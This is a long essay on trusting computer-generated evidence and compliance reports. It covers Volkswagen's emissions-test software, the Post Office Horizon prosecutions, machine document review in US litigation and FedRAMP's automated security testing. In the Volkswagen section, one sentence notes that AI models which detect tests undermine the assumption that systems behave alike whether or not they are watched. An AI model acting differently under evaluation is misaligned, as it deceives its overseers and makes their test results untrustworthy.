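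In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states settled with the five largest mortgage servicers for $25 billion, most of it in relief for borrowers, such as reduced loan balances. The settlement covered robo-signing and other abuses. It required signers to review the evidence themselves and barred servicers from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. An independent monitor oversaw tests on samples of affidavits, much as auditors sample a clerk's work, and a servicer failed if more than 5% contained errors.

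### A test that the car could recognise

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, EPA must certify that the model meets the emission limits. The agency relies mainly on laboratory tests that the manufacturer runs under EPA's procedure. The car's driven wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and instruments measure the exhaust.

Volkswagen's engine software recognised the emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. This reduced wear on some parts and, in some models, saved the fluid that cleans the exhaust, but it released far more nitrogen oxides. An applicant for a certificate must list any software feature that weakens the controls, and Volkswagen left this one out.

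The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. It expected them to be cleaner than European ones. The engineers connected portable analysers to the exhaust pipes of three cars and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars passed the standard test in a California state laboratory.

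Hills and heavy traffic can raise any car's emissions, so a bad road result does not prove cheating. But the third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on similar routes, which made it hard to attribute the other two cars' results to road conditions.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulators retested the updated cars from May 2015, found that road emissions were still too high, and varied the laboratory test until the software no longer recognised it. They and EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception on September 3, and EPA announced it on September 18, saying that it involved about 482,000 cars and emissions of up to 40 times the limit. The company later said that about 11 million cars worldwide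 had the software.

In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back or repair cars and fund environmental projects. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. American courts sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years.

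The laboratory instruments had measured the exhaust correctly, but EPA wrongly assumed that a car would behave the same way when nobody was testing it. AI models that detect tests undermine the same assumption. Power plants under the Acid Rain Program have less opportunity for this kind of cheating because their monitors measure every operating hour. An administrator who knows that the nightly check on two-factor login runs at 2 a.m. could turn the setting on at 1:55. An assessor could expose this with the equivalent of the road test, by trying to log in with only a password at an unannounced hour.

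### Shortfalls that Horizon created

In 1999, the Post Office began moving its branch accounts to Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran the branches. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with the amount implied by its transaction records. If the count was lower, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster.

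Sub-postmasters also had to sign off the accounts before they could start trading in the next period. Some who could neither explain a shortfall nor afford to pay it declared cash they did not have. The Post Office could prosecute cases itself, and it charged many of them with false accounting, theft or both. The false accounting offence was the sub-postmaster's own certification, often signed because of Horizon's figure.

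Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall double on the screen as she followed the Post Office helpline's instructions. The investigator in her case reported finding no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged her with theft. It dropped that charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money, on the understanding that she would not blame Horizon.

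The High Court examined the system itself in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, a claim by 555 people, most of them sub-postmasters. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its 2010 replacement still had a significant number of faults. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

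One of the Horizon faults is named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, where a sub-postmaster was recording the delivery of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen appeared to freeze, so the sub-postmaster kept pressing Enter, and each press recorded the delivery again. Horizon showed four deliveries totalling £32,000, and the smaller branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fraser found that this fault had affected 88 branches between 2010 and 2015. The sub-postmaster had entered the right amount, and the system processed most deliveries correctly, so neither a check on data entry nor a general impression that the computer worked would have revealed the fault.

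The Post Office's expert calculated that software faults were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses, given how many branch accounts Horizon had processed without trouble. The judge rejected the calculation because he did not accept its assumptions. A low fault rate across all branches is also weak evidence about the disputed ones, which were in court because their accounts showed shortfalls.

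The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million. Legal costs and payments to litigation funders took a large part of the claimants' money (Hyde, 2026, *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*).

### Error logs that defendants could not see

Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and more than 200,000 tickets recording reported problems. In the *Bates* litigation, the Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu, not the Post Office, controlled it. Once the claimants' experts had the records, they could identify faults by name and date.

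Individual defendants had never had that chance. In October 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had blamed Horizon, hired an expert and asked repeatedly for its error records. Three days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received an internal report on a fault that could make a branch appear to balance when it did not, but they didn't disclose it to her. Notes of a meeting between the Post Office and Fujitsu about the same fault had recorded the risk that it might give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

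The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. The other three did not depend on Horizon's figures. The court held that the Post Office had known of serious problems, had failed to investigate them or disclose them to defendants, and had "effectively steamrolled" over sub-postmasters who questioned the system. According to the judgment, the Post Office set up a weekly meeting on Horizon faults in 2013, and a barrister advising the Post Office then learned of an instruction to shred the minutes.

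In May 2024, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Act covers offences such as theft and false accounting between September 1996 and December 2018 in branches that used Horizon, and it clears people without reviewing individual cases. Individual appeals would have taken years, so ministers accepted that the Act would also clear some people who were guilty. Even so, one woman from Northumberland, whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998, received the letter overturning her conviction only in February 2026. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that she and her husband had once had a thriving business and now live in a small council house.

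The presumption that computers work was only one cause of these convictions. The Court of Appeal based its decision on failures of disclosure, and many defendants pleaded guilty before any court considered Horizon's reliability. But the presumption let the Post Office treat Horizon's figures as correct unless a defendant produced evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office held. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes this its central complaint about the current law.

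### Proposals to replace the presumption

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable. Its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection programs. The reform would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, which the ministry said included text messages, photographs, data extracted from phones and breathalyser readings.

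If the exemption depends on whether software generated the result, the breathalyser should not qualify, because a program calculates the alcohol level from a sensor's signal. A better reason to exempt it is that the machines British police use for evidence in court check themselves against a gas of known strength before and after each driver's samples. The law could exempt any system whose owner regularly tests it against known answers, which would also give other owners a reason to start testing.

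Peers who wanted faster action tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, which required proof that the computer was working properly, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a copy of the official record. The law reform charity JUSTICE backed the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), partly because of AI and deepfakes. But the ministry had pointed out a year earlier that section 69, if restored, could now apply to every text message and email. Section 69 had also been a weak safeguard. While it was in force, the Post Office prosecuted users of Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used in the 1990s. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that Capture was faulty too, as Parallel Parliament records.

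The *Probable Futures* project at Northumbria University argued in response to the call for evidence that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date, because police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are only probable. Such a system can work as its designers intended and still be wrong in a known share of cases, so a certificate that it was "operating properly" would give a court little help in judging any one result.

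In March 2026, Chakrabarti offered a more flexible clause. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenges it
- the court thinks that nobody could reasonably challenge it
- the court is reasonably satisfied that it is reliable

Rules of court would then have had to give parties a fair opportunity to challenge the evidence. The great majority of cases would have needed no extra work, but a defendant would have had to know enough to make a challenge. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty, so Horizon's figures in her case would have been admitted unchallenged. Baroness Kidron asked how someone who had suffered from a glitch could make a case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged".

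In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021), the barrister Paul Marshall and eight colleagues proposed a two-stage procedure for computer evidence. The party relying on a computer system would first disclose the system's known errors, its audits, and how its owner manages faults, security and software changes. If those documents gave reason to doubt the system, or the party could not produce them, the party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable.

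This seems the most useful of the proposals. Misra would have had a right to the error records before the trial, and the Post Office could not have relied on Horizon without producing them. A well-run company already keeps such records, so the first stage would take little extra work. For the nightly check on two-factor login, it could hand over the list of accounts that the program had failed to read, the vendor's fault notices and the history of changes to the program. But a log contains only the faults that somebody has noticed, and companies may write less down if they have to disclose it. The duty also needs a penalty, because English prosecutors already had to disclose material that might help the defence, and the Post Office broke that rule for years. A party would find the duty much harder to ignore if the court refused to admit the computer's figures until it had complied.

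### The burden on routine cases

Ministers of both main parties have resisted abolishing the presumption, arguing that nearly every criminal case now includes some computer evidence. In debates reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Viscount Camrose said in April 2024 that a change could impede prosecutors, and in December 2024 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch warned of "unnecessary delays". The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that members, most of them judges and lawyers, discussed similar concerns, including the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

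They are right about a rule that required such proof in every case. Section 69 was already taking up hours of trial time in the 1990s, and because of phones and cloud services, an ordinary prosecution now relies on evidence from many more computers. But neither Chakrabarti's second clause nor the two-stage proposal would require full proof in every case.

Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, replied to the ministers that criminal courts in France, Germany and India "have not ground to a halt" under their rules on digital evidence. The minister, Baroness Levitt, had written to him that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication (Parallel Parliament).

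A one-line summary of each country's law is weak evidence, since those countries' procedures differ from England's in many other ways, but German speeding cases offer some support. A government institute approves each type of speed camera, and courts then accept a reading from a properly used and calibrated camera without calling an expert, unless there are specific reasons to doubt it. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court added that an accused driver can in principle see measurement data that the authorities hold outside the case file. Most drivers never ask, so the courts can handle routine cases quickly, and a driver who suspects an error has something to examine. This works for a device that does one job, but accounting software that changes every few months would be much harder to approve in advance.

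### The law in late 2026

Chakrabarti withdrew her clause in March 2026, after the government indicated that it would act through the rules of criminal procedure. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026 (UK Parliament, 2026). On May 1, the Rule Committee approved draft amendments and left ministers to consult the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts concern sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 allows business documents as evidence if the information came from someone who could be expected to know it. If a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, section 129 requires proof that the information was accurate.

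Rules enforcing those sections would help against false or careless data entry, but would do little about a fault like the one at Dalmellington, where the person entered the right figure and the program multiplied it.

Even these changes had not been added to the Criminal Procedure Rules by the autumn. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed a different set of amendments in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on October 5. They did not change the rules on hearsay evidence, so English criminal courts still apply the presumption. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* bases a further argument for reform on a fault in the courts' own computers that had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden.

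The presumption also applies in civil cases, which the ministry's call for evidence did not cover. Lord Arbuthnot asked the minister to consider the civil rules. If those rules stay the same, an English company that sues its insurer after a break-in could still offer its nightly two-factor reports without first proving that the checking program worked. The insurer would have to find any fault in the program.

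## From 2012: courts accept machine document review

In American civil cases where software searches for evidence, opponents have been better able than the English insurer to find the software's faults. Judges began to approve such searches in 2012, largely because the party using the software measured how much evidence the software had missed and because, in the leading case, the other side could watch the search.

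In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents about the dispute. The other side must search its files and hand over what is relevant, except privileged documents such as letters to its lawyers. In a large case, this can mean searching millions of emails. Lawyers traditionally narrowed the files with keywords and then read what was left.

A lawyer must also sign the response. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. A court must penalise a certification that breaks the rule without substantial justification. The signature is therefore a compliance attestation about a search. When software does most of the searching, the lawyer certifies work that no person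 did, much like an officer who signs a machine's compliance report.

### What people missed

Lawyers used to assume they could tell when a search had found enough. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested this on nearly 40,000 documents from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals ran keyword searches for them. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers then randomly sampled the parts of the remaining collection that seemed most likely to contain relevant documents, and the lawyers judged the relevance of these documents without knowing they were samples.

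On average, the searches had found 20% of the relevant documents. This figure was a maximum, because the researchers had not sampled the whole collection. Results for individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Of the documents that the searches did find, 79% were relevant, which may explain the lawyers' confidence, since they could not see what the searches had missed. A search for "accident", for example, will miss an email that refers only to "Tuesday's unfortunate incident".

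Salton (1986), a specialist in text retrieval, objected that the paralegals could have found more relevant documents by widening their searches, though they would also have retrieved more irrelevant ones. That may be true, but people who believe they have already found 75% of the relevant documents have little reason to widen a search.

The alternative to keyword searches was for people to read every document. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared this with technology-assisted review, in which people and software share the work. In its usual form, also called predictive coding, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the examples to score the rest.

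The data came from a 2009 exercise run by a US government standards institute. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron in response to mock requests. Law students and professional review lawyers separately coded samples of the same collection, and the researchers used those samples to estimate how these reviewers would have done on all of it. The table gives recall (the share of relevant documents that a review finds) and precision (the share of the documents found that are relevant).

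| Subject of the request | Manual reviewers | Recall, machine-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, machine-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | Law students | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | Professionals | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
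| Football and gambling on it | Professionals | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. On average, the machine-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the documents.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65% to be plain mistakes and 4% to be debatable. One reviewer, looking for emails about destroying documents, rejected a message whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m.

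The study has one serious limitation, which its authors acknowledge. They used only two of the eleven teams, chosen as the most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had helped to run one of them. They corrected their statistics for the possibility that teams picked from eleven had done well by luck, and the result for precision held. But the study still shows only that two skilled teams did better than these reviewers, which is weak evidence of how an average law firm would do with an average product. People at Cormack's university had also read every document that its team handed over, so for four of the five requests the study compared two ways of using human readers. On the request about football, where relevance was easy to recognise, the professional reviewers did just as well.

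The benchmark depended on human judgment. In an earlier study that Grossman and Cormack describe, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant.

### The first approvals

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, had commented on a draft of Grossman and Cormack's article. In February 2012 he became, as far as he knew, the first judge to approve machine review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted predictive coding in principle but disagreed about how to do it.

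Under the protocol, senior lawyers at MSL coded a random sample of 2,399 documents, along with the results of keyword searches that both sides had suggested. The software would then go through seven rounds of training, with lawyers checking at least 500 documents in each. After that, the lawyers would read another 2,399 documents that the software had discarded. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document that its lawyers had coded, including the irrelevant ones.

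MSL had wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked below the cut-off. He gave five reasons for approving the revised method: the parties' agreement, the number of documents, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost, and MSL's openness.

The plaintiffs objected that his approval protected MSL's lawyers, who would have to certify under Rule 26(g) that they had produced everything. Peck replied that no lawyer searching three million emails by any method could honestly certify that. He read the rule's words "complete and correct" as applying only to the information each side must volunteer at the start of a case. For answers to the other side's requests, the lawyer certifies that the response is reasonable and proportionate. Parker (2017),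 another New York magistrate judge, nevertheless applied "complete and correct" to document production in *Winfield v. City of New York*. Peck's reading fits the text better because the rule sets out separate tests for disclosures and responses.

Even after the signature, the requesting party can ask the court to order a better search. The plaintiffs also complained that the protocol set no limit on how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the search failed. Peck left the limit open, reasoning that missing several documents that repeat known facts might not matter, but missing one highly important document might mean retraining the software.

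Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015), Peck declared it settled, "black letter law" that a party may use machine review on its own documents. He added that courts should not hold machine review to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. By then judges disagreed about whether the opponent was entitled to see the documents used to train the software. Peck thought the opponent could often check the result instead, by looking for gaps in the documents produced and sampling those the software rejected.

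Much of this development depended on a small group of people. In July 2015, Peck appointed Grossman as special master to supervise the machine review in *Rio Tinto*, over Rio Tinto's objection. The judges who approved the method were therefore relying partly on people who had promoted it. However, the US Tax Court had also rejected the tax authority's argument in 2014 that the technology was unproven.

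An English court first approved predictive coding in February 2016, a year after an Irish court had approved it over the defendants' opposition. The English case, *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd* (2016), involved 17.6 million files from back-up tapes, or 3.1 million after duplicates were removed. English rules required a "reasonable search" and did not exclude software. The parties had agreed on predictive coding, and the judge, Master Matthews, found "no factors of any weight pointing in the opposite direction", as *For the First Time, English Court Approves Use of Predictive Coding* (2016) reports.

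### Whether a court can insist on machine review

In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Pauline Hyles, who alleged that the city had demoted her because of her race, wanted it to search its files with machine review. The city preferred keywords. Peck agreed with Hyles that machine review was generally cheaper and better, but refused to order it. He held that the party that owns the files may choose how to search them, as long as the results are reasonable and proportionate. He added that refusing to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but wrote, "We are not there yet." Federal judges in Illinois and Indiana had earlier denied similar requests in cases where the companies had already spent more than $1 million on other methods.

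Chris Dale, a British commentator, thought an English court would have made the order that Peck refused. A Delaware judge had come close to making such an order in 2012, when he told both sides to use predictive coding or explain why they should not, though neither had asked for it. The defendant eventually agreed to use it, and the plaintiff, who had few documents, did not have to.

A court did require the method in the *Winfield* case, a challenge to New York City's rules for allocating affordable housing. The city's lawyers were reading documents one by one, and the plaintiffs complained about the delay. Parker directed the city to finish reading some employees' files and begin using machine review. Peck's refusal was therefore not a universal rule. But Parker was trying to speed up a slow production, not enforcing an opponent's preference from the start.

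The plaintiffs then argued that city lawyers had trained the software badly by marking relevant documents as irrelevant. A production error let them read the text of five documents that the city had meant to withhold as irrelevant, and these looked relevant. The city had also dropped its privilege claim on 15 documents from a sample of 80 and relabelled them as irrelevant. Parker read them and found nearly all at least marginally relevant.

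She nevertheless concluded that 20 mistakes among 100,000 reviewed documents did not cast doubt on the process. This comparison is weak, because nobody had checked 100,000 documents for mistakes. The plaintiffs had found five of the mistakes by accident, and the other 15 came from a much smaller sample. A better reason for her decision was that she had privately examined the city's account of its training and testing. She also ordered the city to give the plaintiffs a random sample of 300 documents it had marked irrelevant, according to CloudNine's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective*. If all 300 were irrelevant, the plaintiffs could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rest had been wrongly marked.

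### Counting what the software missed

Suppose a company has one million documents. The software selects 100,000, and lawyers read those and find 80,000 relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, they draw a random sample of 2,400 from the 900,000 it rejected and find 24 relevant ones. The share of rejected documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

Elusion rate = 24 ÷ 2,400 = 1.0%

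Missed documents ≈ 1.0% × 900,000 = 9,000

Recall ≈ 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 9,000) = 90%

Another random sample would give a slightly different estimate. At 95% confidence, the margin of error on the elusion rate is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,400), or 0.4 percentage points. The software therefore missed about 5,400 to 12,600 documents, and recall is between 86% and 94%.

A low elusion rate by itself can be misleading. If the software had found only 1,000 relevant documents and missed the same 9,000, the elusion rate would still be 1%, but recall would be 10%. A lawyer who reports that "99% of the rejected documents were irrelevant" may therefore be describing a very poor search.

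A sample that seems large enough can also be too small to estimate recall reliably. The *Rio Tinto* protocol used a formula that gives a sample of 2,395 documents for a collection of one million, enough to estimate the share of relevant documents to within two percentage points. That margin does not apply to recall. If the software finds 4,000 relevant documents and the sample of 2,400 contains one that it missed, estimated recall is 91%, but the true figure could be as low as 66%. When relevant documents are rare, lawyers need a much larger sample to estimate recall precisely.

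The example also assumes that the lawyers who read the 100,000 selected documents made no mistakes. Suppose they check 500 of the 20,000 they rejected and find that 25 are relevant. That implies another 1,000 missed documents and lowers recall to 89%.

In January 2018, a federal court in Chicago adopted a protocol that measured both kinds of error. The case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, concerned alleged price-fixing by chicken producers, and Grossman was again the special master. A party that used machine review had to sample 3,000 documents: 500 that its reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. Someone who knew the case then coded the mixed sample without seeing the earlier decisions, which made it harder to excuse a colleague's mistakes.

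A party whose lawyers read every document had to pass a similar test, using 500 documents the lawyers had marked relevant and 2,500 they had marked irrelevant. Under the protocol, recall of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but was not a pass mark, because the importance of the missed documents also counted.

None of these tests covers files that the party never searched. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck left out the emails of seven male employees whose jobs the plaintiffs wanted to compare with their own. The software could not find anything in those accounts, however high its recall.

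### Review by language models

Lawyers can now also use large language models to review documents. A lawyer can describe in writing what is relevant instead of marking examples, and the model applies the description to each document. Sampling the rejected documents works just as well here, because the calculation does not depend on how the software sorted the documents.

Older agreements may not fit models that work only from written instructions. The *Rio Tinto* protocol defined predictive coding as a system that applies lawyers' decisions on a smaller set of documents to the rest, and these models have no such set. That protocol also let the parties use other methods, but a stricter one might not.

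It is also easy to test a model on documents that were already used to refine it. Rio Tinto's vendor kept a control set only for checking the software, not for training it. If a lawyer rewrites the instructions every time the model makes a mistake on the control set, the model's score on that set will improve more than its performance on new documents. The lawyer can avoid this by testing the final instructions on a fresh sample.

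A language model can also give a reason for each decision. The reason may help a lawyer who disagrees with a decision, but it doesn't help anyone find the relevant documents among the 900,000 that nobody reads.

### Compliance reports without an opponent

The courts did not require lawyers to explain the software's internal workings. Peck wrote that he might care less about the "black box" than about whether it found the right documents. An officer who certifies a machine-generated compliance report could likewise have people test a random sample of the accounts the program passed, without telling them the program's results, and keep their findings as evidence of a reasonable inquiry.

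But the software in these cases only found emails, and each email then had to qualify as evidence on its own, whether a person or a program had found it. Peck held that the standards for expert evidence did not apply for this reason, and noted that they would if MSL offered the results of its search as proof at trial. A machine-generated compliance attestation is much harder to justify legally, because the word "compliant" is itself the conclusion that the company wants others to rely on.

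Compliance checks also leave less room for error than document review. A search that misses 10% of the relevant documents may be good enough, because many emails repeat one another and finding the last few can cost more than they are worth. But an attacker may need only one unprotected account. If an assessor tests 300 of a company's 20,000 accounts at random and all 300 have two-factor login, up to about 200 of the company's accounts could still lack it, at 95% confidence. The sample is useful evidence about the checking program, but it cannot support a statement that every account is protected.

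The biggest difference from litigation is that a company filing an annual compliance certificate usually has no opponent checking its work. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* had worked for MSL, so they knew something about its people and records, and they stood to lose money if the search missed a damaging email. The plaintiffs in *Winfield* kept objecting until they obtained a sample. New York's financial regulator receives certificates from many companies and may not examine the facts behind one until after a security breach, as happened with Healthplex. An assessor paid by the company has less reason than a plaintiff to keep looking.

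A regulator could create some of that pressure by choosing the sample itself. It could name the accounts for a password-only login test at short notice and send its own assessor, who would not depend on the company for future contracts.

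## From 2016: regulators that ask for machine-readable proof

A regulator can also ask companies for evidence that its computers can read and recheck. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took up this idea in 2016 as part of RegTech, meaning software that helps companies meet regulatory duties. It later tried to turn the rules behind banks' existing reports into code. The American government's scheme for approving cloud services left its rules in English and asked companies to write code that tests whether they comply.

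### A reporting rule as code

Banks report to regulators on their loans, capital and trades. Each bank's staff read the instructions, decide what they mean, and write programs to extract the figures from the bank's databases. Two banks can therefore report the same facts differently in good faith. In November 2017, the FCA and the Bank of England brought banks and technology firms together for two weeks to see whether a regulator could publish an instruction as code. The participants converted a small part of the rulebook into a program. The regulators continued the work with several large banks in the digital regulatory reporting pilots of 2018 and 2019.

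From 2014, for example, big British lenders had to keep loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to no more than 15% of their new mortgages. To code that rule, someone has to define "loan", "income" and "new mortgage" as items of data, and each bank has to match its own records to those definitions. The program then divides each loan by the borrower's income, counts the results of 4.5 or more, and works out their share of all new mortgages.

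The definitions are much harder than the arithmetic. Suppose a borrower earns £40,000 in salary and £5,000 in overtime, and borrows £190,000. The loan is 4.75 times income without the overtime and 4.2 times with it. A written rule can let each bank decide whether overtime counts, but a program has to either include it or leave it out, so whoever writes the program decides what the rule means.

The pilots showed that a rule could be coded, but ambiguous rules and inconsistent data made it expensive. In January 2020 the Bank of England cited an estimate that British banks spent between £2 billion and £4.5 billion a year on regulatory reporting, so the potential savings were large. Much of the saving depended on banks first adopting common definitions, which meant changing old systems. The regulators did not make coded rules compulsory. Since 2021 their joint programme has concentrated on clearer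 instructions, common definitions and less duplication.

The idea has gone further in derivatives trading, where the industry body ISDA has published shared reporting code since 2022. Its members agree on one interpretation of each rule, but that interpretation is not the law. A firm that files a wrong report because of the code is still responsible for the error. If a regulator wrote the code, a bank that ran it correctly on accurate data would have a much better defence.

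### FedRAMP's move from descriptions to tests

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services for American government agencies. Under its older process, which it now calls Rev5, a provider describes its controls in a written security plan and an independent assessor audits them. The plan often runs from 800 to more than 1,000 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025). A 2022 statute requires agencies to presume that the assessment behind a FedRAMP approval is adequate when they decide whether to use the service, though each agency remains responsible for its own security.

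The same statute calls for the "automation of security assessments and reviews". FedRAMP concluded in April 2025 that producing and reviewing documents automatically would not satisfy this. In March 2025 it had launched a new process, FedRAMP 20x, based on Key Security Indicators. Each indicator is a short description of a security capability, such as limiting network traffic, that a provider can often test automatically and report as true or false. The provider designs its own tests and submits the results in a machine-readable file.

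FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, the rules for the second 20x pilot, required providers to run these tests every seven days for services at the Low level, where a breach would do limited harm, and every three days at the Moderate level. Anything that software could not test, such as a staff procedure, had to be checked every three months. Providers had to treat both a failed test and a failure of the testing process itself as vulnerabilities. Otherwise, a crash might have been mistaken for a clean result. The acid rain programme solved the same problem by making owners report a substitute for every missing reading.

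Assessors had to examine the process that generated the evidence, including whether it covered every part of the service. They could not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to test the process that produced them. This makes sense because a screenshot shows one account's settings at one moment, whereas reading the checking program may reveal that it skips every contractor's account.

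Assessors also could not give an overall recommendation on whether a service met the requirements. They reported their findings, and FedRAMP made the decision. Since providers usually pay their assessors, the ban removed the statement a provider would most want to buy. An assessor could still report findings that were too generous. Assessors could also advise a provider on improving its tests unless this might compromise their objectivity, so an assessor might judge a test it had helped design.

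### Which rules survived in 2026

FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June and announced in *Propelling Change* (2026) that 20x was "no longer just a pilot". The new rules replace the old levels with classes. Class A is an entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to Low, Moderate and High. The table compares the second pilot with three of FedRAMP's new rulesets: *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) and the certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026).

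| | Second pilot | Consolidated Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing | Every 7 days (Low) or 3 days (Moderate) | Every 7 days (Class B) or 3 days (Class C) |
| Failures | Failed tests and failures of the testing process count as vulnerabilities | The same, and so does an out-of-date description of a control |
| Amount of automation | At least 70% of indicators | At least two automated methods per indicator for Class C and four for Class D; one recommended for Class B |
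| Screenshots | Not acceptable, except to test the process behind them | A note tells assessors not to "simply review documentation or screenshots" |
| Overall recommendation | Assessors may not give one | The assessment ruleset contains no ban; assessors supply an overall summary |

FedRAMP kept the timing of the tests but loosened the limits on assessors. The vulnerability ruleset, which includes the seven-day and three-day intervals, becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March. FedRAMP (2026) chose that date to match a June directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

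Counting a failed test as a vulnerability is useful only if the provider then has to fix it. For Class C, the shortest target is two days, for a weakness that attackers can reach from the internet, can probably exploit, and could use to do the most serious harm to agencies. But the rule says only that providers "should" meet this target, and FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) allows exceptions to a "should" if the provider weighs the consequences and documents its decision. The provider also estimates the potential harm itself, and Lunato and Hughes, writing for the cloud company Knox Systems, object that it can set the rating "arbitrarily". This is a serious flaw, because a lower rating gives the provider more time.

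Requiring two automated methods helps only if they fail in different ways. If each method misses 5% of unprotected accounts and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of those accounts. But if both work from the same incomplete list, both will miss any account that is not on it. The rule requires two methods but does not require them to use different data.

### What the pilots found

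The first pilot drew 26 complete submissions in the summer of 2025, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. FedRAMP had reviewed only 13 by the end of September because demand was higher than expected. It counts an initial 12 authorisations, its term for approvals at the time. The second pilot ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and tested the Moderate level. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions, approved the first group on March 6, and had approved six more providers by April 27. The pilot required automated tests for at least 70% of indicators, according to AWS, while the programme's broader goal was more than 80% of requirements.

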